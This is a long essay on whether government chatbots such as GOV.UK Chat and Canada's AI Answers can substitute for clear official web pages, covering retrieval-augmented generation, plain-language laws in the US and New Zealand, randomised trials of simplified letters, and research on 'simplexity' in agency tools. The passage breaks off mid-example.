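# Government chatbots as a substitute for clear official information

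## How official information fails readers and what a chatbot adds

A government chatbot is a program on an official website or app that answers questions about public services, such as who can claim a benefit, what a licence costs, or when a tax return is due. Its answers should come from existing official web pages and documents, called its source pages. In May 2026 the United Kingdom opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app. Canada has run trials of AI Answers on its federal website, Canada.ca. Portugal's assistant, open since January 2025, covers more than 2,300 public services, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026).

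Public bodies build chatbots because many people cannot find the right official page, or cannot understand it when they do. The other way to help them is to fix the pages. How far a chatbot can replace that work depends on what is wrong with the pages and how the chatbot turns them into answers. It also depends on who notices and corrects mistakes when people act on an answer without seeing the page.

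### What goes wrong with official pages

Much of the trouble is that information on one matter is spread over several pages, sites or agencies, which may disagree. The Government of Canada (2025) published a sample exchange with AI Answers in which a pensioner who already had direct deposit for tax refunds could not understand why the state pension kept arriving by cheque. The tax agency and the pension programme do not automatically share that information, so the pensioner had to sign up twice. Someone who thinks of the government as one body has no reason to expect this. Businesses have the same problem. Di Tunno and Starr (2026) describe work at the UK's Department for Business and Trade in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*. They mention commercial brewing as a task that needs a single page listing all its regulations, because several departments and regulators hold the guidance.

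Pages also go out of date. Di Tunno and Starr describe a search for the cost of setting up a charity, where an AI-written summary at the top of the results gave £13 online and £40 by post. Those figures came from a neglected GOV.UK page that happened to mention charities. The main government page correctly listed the fee for incorporating a company, which had been £100 online and £124 by post since 1 February 2026.

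Such pages stay online because nobody clearly owns them. In *Content isn't static*, Wilson (2026) describes trying to find out who was responsible for a batch of pages in the same department. Ministries had merged and split since the pages went up, and the page labels often no longer matched the team in charge. The people Wilson contacted were wary of removing something they had not created, so pages stayed up by default. When Di Tunno and Starr's colleagues searched for guidance with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time, they immediately found 150 pages.

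That is a small fraction of GOV.UK, which had about 700,000 pages in February 2024 and has grown substantially since. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat draws its answers from the site's roughly 80,000 pages of guidance. Most of the site has few readers. An older count, reported in Holyrood's *Three-quarters of GOV.UK content looked at by less than 10 people*, found that three-quarters of the content had fewer than 10 readers a month. A wrong page did little harm when nobody opened it, but software that searches a whole site for the closest match to an unusual question can bring that page back into use, as happened with the charity fee.

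Some official pages are correct and current, but the people who need them cannot understand them. The remedy is plain language, which means wording, structure and design that let the intended readers find, understand and use what they need. Sometimes no page covers the reader's situation. Sometimes the format is the obstacle, as when an agency publishes a form as a scanned image that a blind person's screen reader cannot read aloud. In *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services*, which discusses a planned New Zealand chatbot, the legal scholar Nessa Lynch points out that barriers of disability, language and poor internet access fall hardest on the people who most need the information.

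### Scripted and generative chatbots

Older types of chatbot are scripted, meaning that staff write the answers in advance and the program matches each question to one of them. UK government guidance from 2020, *Using chatbots and webchat tools*, distinguishes several ways of matching questions to answers. A menu lets the user pick from fixed options. A keyword system looks for particular words in a typed question. More advanced systems use example phrasings supplied by staff, called "utterances", to identify what the user wants to do, called the "intent".

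The UK tax authority's assistant worked largely like this in 2022. By then it had handled more than 3 million queries, and over 1.3 million customers had gone to it first to recover a username or password, according to HMRC's *6 tips for building a genuinely helpful chatbot* (2022). When one answer did not fit everyone, it asked follow-up questions, for instance to tell people what they had to do to renew their tax credits. The method suits common questions with short answers but copes badly with the rest. Each scripted answer also repeats a rule stated elsewhere, so if an income limit changes, somebody has to remember to update the script as well as the page.

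A generative chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to write a new answer to each question. It can cover thousands of subjects without anyone drafting a reply for each, but no official reads an answer before the citizen does.

### From a question to an answer

Left to itself, a language model would answer from whatever it absorbed in training, which may be years old or wrong. Government systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation: the system first finds relevant passages and then has the model write an answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out how the British version does this. (The service is the part of government that built GOV.UK Chat.)

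Before anyone asks a question, the system filters GOV.UK's content by labels attached to each page, favouring authoritative and current material. It then splits the pages into sections and keeps the headings, so that a sentence about "the limit" still appears with the name of the scheme. A separate model converts each section into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

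When a message arrives, one filter blocks inappropriate requests and a router classifies the message. The system answers a greeting with a greeting, and it handles requests for advice differently from questions that published guidance can answer. For questions that guidance can answer, it also turns the question into numbers and finds the sections whose numbers are closest. This is semantic search, and it can match "money for a new baby" to a page on maternity benefits that contains none of those words. A second ranking then reorders the sections by document type and how current they are. Only the top-ranked sections go to the language model.

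The model receives the question and GOV.UK guidance, with instructions to use nothing else. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model should give a partial answer. A further filter checks the draft, and the user then sees the answer with links to the pages it draws on. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the links let people compare the answer with those pages before they act.

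Canada's AI Answers searches for and downloads the relevant pages each time somebody asks a question, so an amended page can affect the next answer, whereas a system that searches a stored copy has to refresh the copy first. AI Answers also gives only one link. Gil Côté, its product manager, says in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026) that a list of links leaves people wondering which to trust. A single link is sensible for a reader in a hurry, but it hides any disagreement between pages.

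Groundedness and accuracy are easy to confuse. Groundedness is the degree to which an answer contains only information from the retrieved passages. Accuracy is the share of answers that judges count as correct, which depends on what they compare the answers with. The Government Digital Service's list of criteria defines factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK sources, so an answer copied from an incorrect GOV.UK page could pass both tests.

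### One grant, two income limits

An invented example helps distinguish the possible errors. An agency pays a heating grant to people whose total income before tax is no more than £18,000. The limit used to be £20,000, and both figures are still online, on different pages. A carer with £17,000 in wages and a £2,000 pension asks the chatbot whether she qualifies. Her total income is £19,000, so the correct answer is no.

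Suppose the agency announced the lower limit in a news item but left the old figure of £20,000 on the main grant page. The search correctly selects the main page, the model copies the figure accurately, and the final check confirms that the answer matches the passage. The link then takes the carer to a page showing the same figure. Every part of the chatbot has worked, but because the source is wrong, she will still apply for a grant she cannot get.

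Suppose instead that the main page has the correct figure of £18,000, but a forgotten leaflet for carers still has the old one. Because she mentioned being a carer, the search ranks the leaflet first and doesn't pass the main page to the model. The system has retrieved the wrong passage, much as the AI summary did with the charity fee.

Alternatively, the search could return the right sentence, about total income before tax, but the model could write that income *after* tax must not exceed £18,000. Her income may well be below that after tax. In this case the pages and the search results are both correct, and the model introduces the error.

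Finally, the chatbot could state the rule correctly but misapply it to the carer. It compares the limit with her wages, leaves out the pension and tells her she qualifies. The Government Digital Service says in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to provide advice, so it should not rule on a case like hers. But then she has to do the sum herself, and she could just as easily forget the pension.

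A better model can fix the misstatement and the misapplication by interpreting "before tax" more carefully and checking for other income before it answers. A clearer page also helps, because a model is likely to misinterpret a sentence that confuses people. Improving the search or taking the leaflet down can fix the retrieval error. Di Tunno and Starr's department chose to take pages down and redirect visitors, partly because people in its user research had skipped over banners marking a page as withdrawn, and partly to keep AI systems from picking up the pages.

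Engineers can trace some of these errors with a procedure from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which works backwards from the passages known to contain the answer. If the search found such a passage but the second ranking discarded it, the ranking caused the error. If more than half of those passages reached the model and the answer is still wrong, the error arose when the model wrote the answer. But the procedure assumes the passages are correct, so it would never detect the wrong figure on the main grant page.

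When an official page is wrong, the only fix is to correct the page. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), which gave five language models multiple-choice questions and reference documents, some deliberately corrupted. With clean documents, every model scored between 98.6% and 100%. When the documents contained a plausible wrong answer in the same authoritative tone, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell to about 75%, slightly below the 78.6% it scored with no documents. The other four scored between 25% and 53%.

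Newer models may resist false information better, but the test was easier than a government chatbot's task in one respect. Its questions came from academic subjects, where a model can recognise a false statement because it learned the true one in training. It won't have learned the income limit of a minor grant that way. If £20,000 is the only figure the system finds, even a model that reads perfectly has no reason to doubt it.

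A good model that sees both figures might prefer the newer page, or tell the carer that the pages disagree and she should ring the agency. An ordinary system may do neither. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of two vitamin D recommendations, from 2010 and 2020, which a system could retrieve together and blend into one answer without mentioning the conflict. The right response depends on why the figures differ. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates outdated information, where the model should follow the recent source, from complementary information, where both sources are right about different things. The carer's two figures would be complementary if, for example, £20,000 were the limit for couples. On the paper's 458 test questions, the best model identified the type of conflict correctly 65.3% of the time. The models tested are now old, and current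 ones probably do better.

The date a page last changed doesn't reliably show whether its figures are current. An agency may fix a spelling mistake and leave a three-year-old figure in place. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) told models the current date and when each document had last changed, and instructed them to favour recent information. An outdated passage beside the current one still cut performance by at least 20%, though again these were small models that have since been surpassed. A modern system should be able to identify the current figure when the pages make it clear. When they don't, someone at the agency has to specify which figure is in force.

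### What "substitute" can mean

Arguments about chatbots often mix up three different claims. One is that a chatbot serves readers as well as a good page would. The Government Digital Service comes close to making this claim when it presents GOV.UK Chat as an alternative to navigating or searching 80,000 pages of guidance. Testing the claim requires comparing readers who use a chatbot with readers who use a well-written page, because a chatbot could easily outperform the current pages and still do worse than properly rewritten ones. An early experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team found that people with a chatbot on the page were slower and slightly less accurate than people without one.

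Another claim is that the chatbot takes money and staff that would have gone into repairing pages. This depends on where the money came from, not on how good the chatbot is. A public body can settle the question only by showing what it spent on the chatbot and on repairing pages.

Last, a chatbot may weaken an agency's motive to improve its pages. Complaints, phone calls and failed searches push agencies to fix a page, and a chatbot could reduce all three. Public Sector Network's *We Don’t Need Smarter Chatbots—We Need Smarter Content* warns of "a false sense of progress". A chatbot that serves its users well might do the most damage here, because complaints would fall while people who do not use it kept reading the old pages. GOV.UK Chat, for example, launched only in a smartphone app, so people without the app could not use it.

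### Content first, chatbot first, or both

In its 2022 guidance, the Government of Canada told departments considering a chatbot to look first for obvious problems in their web content, using analytics, user testing and the questions that callers ask. It observed that requests for a chatbot tend to arrive when call centres are swamped. It said a chatbot "shouldn't be your first line of defense" and should never divert resources from good web content. For rules that depend on circumstances, it suggested a cheaper option, a short series of interactive questions that leads each person to the part that applies.

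Content Design London's *Chatbots can't fix disorganised content* argues that a site becomes unusable because of how the organisation behaves. Too many people are allowed to publish, teams don't know what other teams have written, and nobody has the authority or nerve to tell a colleague that a page must go. The writer once worked somewhere that had eight departments publishing Hallowe'en recipes, some of them identical. According to the essay, a chatbot lets everyone keep their pages and avoid the argument, but it also works poorly because it has to search the same disorganised content. The essay accepts tools that tailor results and hide complexity from the user, but objects to using a chatbot to find things on a site that people cannot navigate.

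Some of this reasoning dates from when chatbots were scripted. The Canadian guidance said in 2022 that there was "no magic" for turning existing web pages into a chatbot, and that teams would have to design every intent and allow for every spelling mistake. Retrieval-augmented generation can now turn existing pages into a chatbot, so the cost argument is weaker. The argument about bad sources is stronger, because generated answers don't get the editorial review that scripted ones did.

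More recently, content-first writers have also pointed out that the public already uses commercial chatbots. Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, reports that visits to GOV.UK from links in ChatGPT rose by 346% between January and September 2025, and treats such tools as one more channel for the same information. On this view, repairing a page helps readers on the site, people using commercial assistants and the government's own chatbot. Bishop, Canellakis and Rucker, writing for a US nonprofit that helps governments with technology, suggest in *What is a chatbot, anyway?* that governments use language models internally to redraft hard pages in simpler words for staff to check.

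The AI Answers team, however, argues that improving pages "alone cannot fully address" the difficulty of finding one's way through so much material. Departments already use the feedback that visitors leave on Canada.ca, some 3,000 comments a day, to make such improvements. Côté says the difficulty is not really anybody's fault, given the number of pages and institutions and the complexity of the information. Many people do not know whether a matter is federal, provincial or municipal, and AI Answers tells those who ask about a driving licence that it is not a federal responsibility. The team has a point, because even if every page on a large site were accurate and clear, a person whose problem involves three agencies would still have to find three pages and put them together. Interactive questions and signposting pages can do some of that work, but only for problems that staff have foreseen.

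The Government of Canada now tells departments that AI Answers, once it launches, should meet their users' needs in most cases. A shared service saves each department the cost of building its own chatbot, but departments still have to do some of the work. In the third trial, staff from partner departments evaluated at least a quarter of the questions related to their content.

A third view values chatbots because that labour exposes bad content. Staff who grade answers have to read the source pages closely, and in the Canadian trial each partner department found faults in its own pages that way. In 2022 HMRC's team was reviewing chat transcripts for the same purpose, and said it was better to solve a problem at its source than to write more support material. Côté describes a "virtuous loop" in which work on the content improves the chatbot and work on the chatbot improves the content. If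 the loop works, a chatbot increases the pressure to fix pages instead of relieving it. But the graders' findings must reach someone with the authority to change the page, and Wilson's search for owners suggests that there may be no such person.

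## Fixing the source: plain-language laws and rewriting experiments

One answer to pages without owners is a law that makes named officials responsible for clear writing. The United States passed such a law in 2010 and New Zealand in 2022. The public cannot enforce either law, and New Zealand's government moved to repeal its own after about two years. Experiments give better evidence of what clearer writing achieves, although the largest ones tested letters rather than web pages.

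### The Plain Writing Act

The US Congress passed the *Plain Writing Act of 2010* to promote government communication "that the public can understand and use". It defines plain writing as clear, concise, well-organised writing that follows other best practices suited to the subject and audience.

The Act covers any document that people need to get a federal benefit or service or to file taxes, as well as documents that give information about a benefit or service or explain how to comply with a federal requirement. These include letters, forms, notices and instructions, on paper or online, so an agency's web page about a grant would normally fall under the Act. The Act does not cover regulations, so an agency must explain a rule plainly but can leave the rule itself convoluted. It binds only federal executive agencies, not states or cities.

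Each agency head had nine months to put a senior official in charge, train staff, set up a process for checking compliance and open a plain-writing section on the agency's website. The agency must use that section to take public comments on how it is carrying out the Act and to publish a compliance report every year. From October 2011, agencies had to use plain writing in every covered document they issued or substantially revised.

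The words "substantially revised" leave a large gap, because a page that was online in 2011 and that nobody has rewritten since is exempt. Such a law would not cover most abandoned pages like those Di Tunno and Starr's colleagues found in Britain. The Act also treats each document separately, so both conflicting pages in the heating-grant example could comply as long as each is well written.

Courts cannot review whether an agency has complied, and the Act creates no right that anyone can enforce. Someone who misses a benefit because a notice was incomprehensible cannot sue under the Act, and a campaign group cannot use it to get a court to order a rewrite. One argument for this restriction is that clarity is a matter of degree, so a dissatisfied claimant could argue that almost any form was unclear. But the restriction leaves enforcement to the agencies themselves, members of Congress who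 read the reports, and outsiders who publicly embarrass agencies. An official compilation of the Act available in April 2026 lists no amendments, so the restriction still stands.

### The 2018 law on federal websites

In December 2018 Congress passed the *21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act* (2018), which sets standards for federal websites but does not mention plain language. New and redesigned sites must be accessible to disabled people, look consistent, have a search function, use a secure connection, work on phones and offer a more customised experience. Agencies must also design them around users' needs and keep testing them. These requirements apply only "to the greatest extent practicable".

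Another requirement comes close to addressing fragmentation. New sites must not overlap with or duplicate older ones, and agencies must regularly review, eliminate and consolidate their old sites. This goes beyond the Plain Writing Act, which an agency can satisfy without deleting anything. But the duty falls on each agency separately, so when two agencies each publish part of the answer to a question, nobody has to bring the parts together.

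Agencies had a year to review all their existing sites and send Congress a list of the most used or most important. The list had to show which sites needed modernising first, how long the work would take and what it would cost. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act* page is one such list. Starting with popular sites helps the most readers when people find pages by browsing, but it makes less sense once a chatbot can draw its answers from a neglected page.

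Later guidance from the White House budget office filled some gaps in the Act. According to GovFresh's *21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act*, a guide to the law, agencies must make their sites easy to understand and discover, and must work out which questions and tasks bring most people there. The Act has no penalty for agencies that fall behind, and its requirement for yearly progress reports ran only until December 2023. As of January 2026, the official compilation showed no amendments.

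A chatbot is presumably a "digital service" under the 2018 Act, although Congress did not define the term. If so, a federal agency that launches one must test it against users' needs and make it work for disabled people. The agency must also keep another way to complete its digital services, such as in person or on paper, for people who cannot use them online.

### New Zealand's law and the attempt to repeal it

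New Zealand's *Plain Language Act 2022* came into force in April 2023. It requires government departments and Crown agents, a class of public body established by statute, to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their documents for the general public use language that is clear, concise, well organised and appropriate to the audience. The Act covers information about services and how to get them, explanations of legal requirements, and public education. It applies only to documents in English.

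As in the United States, the duty applies to older documents only after a substantial revision, which the New Zealand Act defines as any change that is more than minor. The duty then covers all of the document that is meant for the public, including the unchanged parts. An official can therefore correct one figure on an old page without rewriting the rest. A bigger correction requires more work, which may tempt a busy team to keep its changes small.

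Each agency must appoint a plain language officer to educate staff, deal with feedback from the public and ensure compliance. The agency reports every year to the Public Service Commissioner, who reports to a minister. The minister presents the Commissioner's report to Parliament. Departments owe their duty only to the Commissioner, and Crown agents only to their minister. As in the United States, nobody can enforce the Act in court.

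The government that took office in late 2023 decided to abolish these arrangements. The Public Service Commission's disclosure statement for the *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025) gives the government's view that the required activities "do not directly contribute to the better use of plain language" and use resources inefficiently. Agencies could still write plainly without the Act. When the bill passed its first reading in April 2025, the minister responsible, Judith Collins, called the Act "a waste of time and money" and said it had created a problem instead of fixing one (*Plain Language Act Repeal Bill Passes First Reading*).

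The evidence for repeal was thin. The Commission's statement records no evaluation of the Act, no analysis of the size of the costs and benefits, and no consultation outside government, explaining that the requirements are internal to the public service. In its submission on the *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill*, DPA, a disabled people's organisation, argued that the government had not given the Act enough time to work and should have consulted disabled people. It also said that repeal would breach Article 21 of the United Nations disability convention, on access to information. The Commission said that New Zealand has no specific international obligations on plain language, though plain language may indirectly help it meet other international obligations.

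The bill was still waiting for its second reading on 7 September 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's record of the *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2026). The House last sat on 23 September, and Parliament dissolved on 1 October. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Constitution Amendment Act 2005*, unfinished bills lapse at dissolution, although the next Parliament may reinstate them. So unless MPs passed the bill in their final fortnight, the Plain Language Act is still in force, and repealing it depends on the new Parliament. The three parties of the outgoing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats in the election of 7 November, one short of a majority.

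### Do these laws cover a chatbot's answers?

Parliament and Congress wrote these laws with documents in mind, and it is unclear how far they apply to chatbots. New Zealand's definition of a document includes any text on a screen, but the duty applies only if the agency considers the document meant for the public generally. The Act covers a template for letters to many applicants, but not an email to one applicant about her application.

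On that reasoning, the prepared answers in a scripted chatbot look like templates, so the agency would have to write them plainly. An answer that a generative chatbot composes for one person looks more like the email. An agency that moved its explanations from web pages into a generative chatbot could then argue that the plain-language duty no longer applied to them. Others could argue that the duty still applied, since the chatbot as a whole serves the general public. The position in the United States is somewhat simpler, because the Plain Writing Act has no exception for documents addressed to one person, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as a document that the agency "issues".

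Current language models usually write well, so this matters less for clarity than for oversight. An agency cannot list a chatbot's answers in a compliance report in advance, because the chatbot writes each one only when somebody asks a question.

### What the report cards measure

The longest-running outside check on the Plain Writing Act was the *Federal Report Card*, in which the Center for Plain Language, a US non-profit, graded federal agencies nearly every year from 2012. The report card traditionally had two parts, one for complying with the Act's procedures and one for writing and design.

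The two grades could differ widely. The Center for Plain Language's *2021 Federal Plain Language Report Card* assessed 21 agencies. Two-thirds earned an A for staffing, training and annual reporting, but the average grade for writing was only a B-. The Department of the Interior raised its procedure grade from an F to an A+ in a single year, which shows how quickly an agency can improve that grade by making appointments and filing reports. These grades give some support to the New Zealand government's complaint that such activities do not directly produce clearer documents.

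Pages that agencies worked on did improve. The judges graded two pages from each agency, one about coronavirus and one about requesting government records under freedom-of-information law. The coronavirus pages' average rose from a C to a B in a year, and the Small Business Administration went from a C to an A. The pages on records requests averaged a C+, and most were full of legal language and unnecessary detail. Agencies had rewritten the coronavirus pages under intense public attention, which may explain the improvement better than the law does, since the law applied equally to both kinds of page.

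It is hard to see any trend since then. The average writing grade fell to a C in 2022, according to PR Daily's *Lessons in plain language from federal government's bad 'report card'*. It was back at B- in the Center for Plain Language's *2024 Federal Plain Language Report Card*, but that edition graded just ten pages, from a different selection of services. The pages on student loan forgiveness for public servants and on reporting housing discrimination each got an A, while a Department of Labor page on claiming disability benefits got a D. Federal websites were less readable in 2016 than in 2011, according to a software company's index reported by Route Fifty (2016).

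None of these grades measures what readers understood. In 2024, teams of three plain-language professionals scored each page against a list of questions, including whether the intended audience could find, understand and act on the information. Their predictions are reasonable, but the Center does not describe giving the pages to members of the public and checking what they learned. The judges also weren't specialists in loan forgiveness or disability benefits, so they could spot a confusing sentence more easily than an outdated income limit.

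Readability formulas are weaker still. They typically score a text by word and sentence length, so a short, ambiguous sentence scores well. The writing researcher Karen Schriver calls most of these formulas outdated. In *Plain Language in the US Gains Momentum*, she considers the best benchmark to be usability testing, which means watching people try to use the text.

The International Organization for Standardization takes a similar view in its 2023 plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1. Under the standard's four principles, readers should get what they need and easily find, understand and use it. The standard recommends that writers evaluate a document with readers and keep evaluating it once it is in use. It is voluntary, so it binds an agency only if a law, a contract or the agency's own policy adopts it. The four headings of the 2024 report card closely match these principles, but expert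 judges decided whether a page met them.

Even this limited scrutiny has shrunk. The Center for Plain Language's *2025 Report Card* announced that the organisation would grade a different sector each year, beginning with medical communications. Federal agencies still publish their own assessments. The US health department (HHS) describes its "continued compliance" and its accomplishments during 2025 in its *2026 Plain Writing Act Compliance Report*.

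### Experiments with official letters

The strongest evidence that clearer official writing changes what people do comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which version. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) reports a trial run with the US tax authority on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people with low earnings. The researchers sent letters to 35,050 people who had filed a tax return and appeared to qualify, but had not claimed the credit even after an earlier notice. Together they had left about $26 million unclaimed, or roughly $740 each.

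Some people received a dense notice much like the official one. Others received a shorter notice with a cleaner layout, which sometimes also showed the amount they might get. About 14% of those sent the dense notice claimed the money, compared with about 23% of those sent the simple one. When the simple notice also showed a large possible amount, the share rose to about 31%. Simplifying the notice alone therefore produced about one extra claim for every 11 letters, at almost no extra cost. Messages meant to reduce the stigma of claiming did not help.

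*How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (De Neve, Imbert, Spinnewijn and colleagues, 2021) reports five larger-scale experiments with the Belgian tax authority, covering all of the country's income taxpayers and several stages of the tax process. Simplified letters led more people to comply. Warnings about penalties added to the effect, but appeals to civic duty did not work. The gap between recipients of the old and new letters narrowed over time because the authority pursued those who had not paid. Simplification still saved money, since the authority had fewer people to pursue, and it was far more cost-effective than ordinary enforcement. Compliance was also better in the following tax year.

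Both teams measured what people did but not what they understood. A letter that displays a large sum may persuade people to claim without teaching them anything about the rules. That distinction hardly matters to a tax authority, but it does to someone like the carer in the heating-grant example, who needs to work out that she does not qualify. A rewrite that prompted her to apply would count as a success in a trial that measured only applications.

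Simplification has also failed. Linos, Prohofsky, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, tested messages about the same tax credit in six experiments with about a million observations in total. They varied the wording, design, sender and medium. None of these changes had a detectable effect on whether households filed a return or claimed the credit.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups faced different tasks. Bhargava and Manoli's recipients had already filed a return and only had to complete a short worksheet. Many of the households in the later experiments had to file a whole tax return first, and a clearer message did not reduce that work. Likewise, a chatbot can explain how to file, but a better explanation will not get people the money if the filing itself stops them.

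### Experiments with wording

Researchers have studied why legal text is hard to read by comparing differently worded versions of a passage with the same content. In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) first analysed about 10 million words of contracts and other English texts. The contracts had far more rare jargon, more passive verbs and more clauses in the middle of other clauses. In two experiments, 184 participants then read passages with these features and equivalent passages without them. Participants, including experienced readers, remembered and understood less of the versions with the legal features.

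Clauses inside clauses hurt readers' recall the most. An invented rule shows why: "An applicant who, having received a notice that the agency issued after 1 April, fails to reply within 30 days loses the grant." The reader has to keep "applicant" in mind through two interruptions before learning what the applicant loses. The same rule could be written as "If you get a notice dated after 1 April, reply within 30 days. Otherwise you will lose the grant."

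Officials sometimes defend legal wording as precise. The same three researchers tested this defence with practising lawyers in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023). The lawyers also understood and remembered simplified contracts better, and they judged them just as enforceable. This weakens the defence for many ordinary sentences, but it does not show that every rule can be shortened. Some are long because they include exceptions that matter to the people they affect.

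Those experiments tested contracts, while *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* (Morkes and Nielsen, 1997) tested web pages, using five versions of a site about tourism in Nebraska. Cutting the text by about half raised a combined score for speed, errors, memory and satisfaction by 58%. A version that was also easier to scan and free of promotional language scored 124% higher than the original. The study had only 51 participants, its original text was deliberately full of marketing claims, and people now read the web on phones. But its participants were looking for answers on a website, so it is more relevant to official web pages than studies of tax letters are.

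### The limits of rewriting

The tax experiments worked partly because the authority knew whom to write to. It had the recipients' returns, could see that they probably qualified, and sent them the notice directly. People who have never heard of a benefit don't look up its rules on a web page or ask a chatbot about them. For money that people don't know they can claim, a letter to those who probably qualify may do more than either.

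For people who do reach the page, rewriting it can prevent some of the errors in the heating-grant example. The new page could tell the carer to add up her wages, pensions and any other income before tax, and say that she cannot get the grant if the total is more than £18,000. But if the writer uses the wrong figure, a clearer page could make things worse, because more people will understand it and act on it.

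Rewriting also does not change how government is organised. A clearer page might spare the Canadian pensioner some confusion and perhaps a phone call, but the pensioner will still have to sign up twice unless the tax agency and the pension programme change how they share information.

Describing a complicated rule in simpler words does not make the rule itself simpler. If a limit is higher for couples, lower for homeowners and different in the first year, a short page must either leave something out or send readers to the details. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for presenting complex law as simple without showing or reducing its complexity, which a web page can do as easily as a chatbot.

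Pages also need upkeep, because one written perfectly this year may be wrong next April, when rates change. If an agency spent two staff-hours a year on each page, one for a writer and one for someone who knows the rule, a collection as large as the 80,000 pages behind GOV.UK Chat would take 160,000 hours a year, or about 100 full-time staff. The two hours are an assumption, and many pages need less. New Zealand's government objected to the cost of complying with its Act but published no estimate of that cost, so its case offers no better figure.

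Deleting pages is the cheapest way to reduce review costs, since deleted pages need no review. Besides helping with drafting, language models should now be able to search a whole site for inconsistent figures. Publishing rules and rates in machine-readable form would let an agency change a number once and update it everywhere. Someone with authority still has to decide which number is right, so it is harder to save experts' time than writers' time.

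Trials of letters cannot show whether a chatbot serves readers as well as a rewritten page, and the Behavioural Insights Team's early experiment does not settle the question either. A fair trial would give people the same task and randomly assign them to the existing page, a rewritten page, a chatbot that uses the existing page, or a chatbot that uses the rewritten one. It would record whether they reached the right conclusion about their own case, how long they took and how sure they were. Without the fourth group, nobody could tell whether a chatbot makes rewriting unnecessary or works well only after the page has been rewritten.

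## Comparing chatbot answers with the law they explain

A trial of that kind needs someone to decide which conclusions are right. For tax or immigration questions, the agency's page can't settle this, because it only summarises statutes, regulations and court decisions. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have compared US agencies' automated answers with the underlying law. They found that some answers agreed with the agency's own guidance but could still mislead the person asking.

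### Two tools and ten interviews

Blank and Osofsky's research began around 2015 with ordinary tax guidance. They noticed that the tax agency's publications and forms often simplified legal standards and played down exceptions, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). They turned to automated tools in 2019 and by 2023 had examined those of every federal agency, as they recount in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025), a chapter of their book *Automated Agencies*.

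Some of the tools were little more than search boxes. Blank and Osofsky chose two of the most developed for close legal analysis, as they explain in *Automated Agencies*, a 2023 article with the same title as the book. Emma, the immigration service's assistant, lets people type a question in their own words. It identifies the topic, returns a prepared answer and opens a web page. By 2020 it had responded to more than 35 million questions.

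The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs the other tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, which covered 55 topics in January 2021. Both are scripted chatbots. Users of the IRS tool pick a topic and answer fixed questions, and each reply determines the next question until the tool reaches a prepared answer.

Blank and Osofsky asked each tool hypothetical users' questions and compared the answers with the statutes, rulings and cases a lawyer would consult. In autumn 2021 they also conducted ten interviews with officials from the immigration service, the IRS, the federal student-aid office and the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies build such tools. They had hoped to include agencies without well-developed tools but could not arrange it, and they did not interview users.

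### Simplexity

Blank and Osofsky find "simplexity" in all these tools, meaning that the tools explain the law simply without showing that it is still complex. Only a new statute or regulation could simplify the law itself.

In one small example, anyone who picked artificial teeth from the tax tool's list of medical expenses got the answer that the cost was deductible. But tax law excludes cosmetic work unless it corrects a deformity caused by a birth defect, an injury or a disease. So although the answer is correct for most people who need dentures, it is wrong for an aspiring model who buys artificial teeth purely for appearance.

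Agencies have good reasons to write like this. The Plain Writing Act requires them to be concise, and Blank and Osofsky argue in the book's chapter *Simplexity* (2025) that people who use online tools expect even simpler explanations than readers of printed guidance do. The easiest way to be brief is to state the rule for the usual case and leave out any exceptions. When the law is unsettled, the agency must either state the legal test and leave the user to interpret it or pick one reading, which makes the answer look more certain than the law is.

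### An eight-month absence

Blank and Osofsky imagine a U.S. permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative without endangering her immigration status. She asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that they are free to travel, and that a trip of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". It added that people who no longer intend to make the United States their permanent home can lose that status, and listed the documents a traveller needs.

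The chatbot's answer was accurate about permanent residence. But many permanent residents plan to become citizens, which normally requires five years of continuous residence. Under the regulations, an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless the applicant can convince the immigration service otherwise. A resident who was away that long could therefore keep her status but delay her citizenship.

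The immigration service's website did contain the warning. To reach it from Emma's answer, the user would have had to click a link about "physical presence" requirements, read a prepared answer about a different test, and then read the web page that opened underneath. The physical presence test requires 30 months in the country out of the previous five years, so someone could still pass it after an eight-month trip. The travel page that Emma opened at the start also had the information, but only inside a collapsed tab labelled for trips of more than a year.

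A lawyer would probably have raised citizenship without being asked. Emma matched the user's question to permanent residence and returned the text for that topic. This error resembles the retrieval error in the heating-grant example, except that here every sentence in the answer was true.

### A business degree

The article's next example is a car salesman at a dealership who is considering a Master of Business Administration (MBA) to move into management. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his employer or trade. He answers no, because the dealership doesn't require it. After a few more questions, the tool tells him that the cost is deductible.

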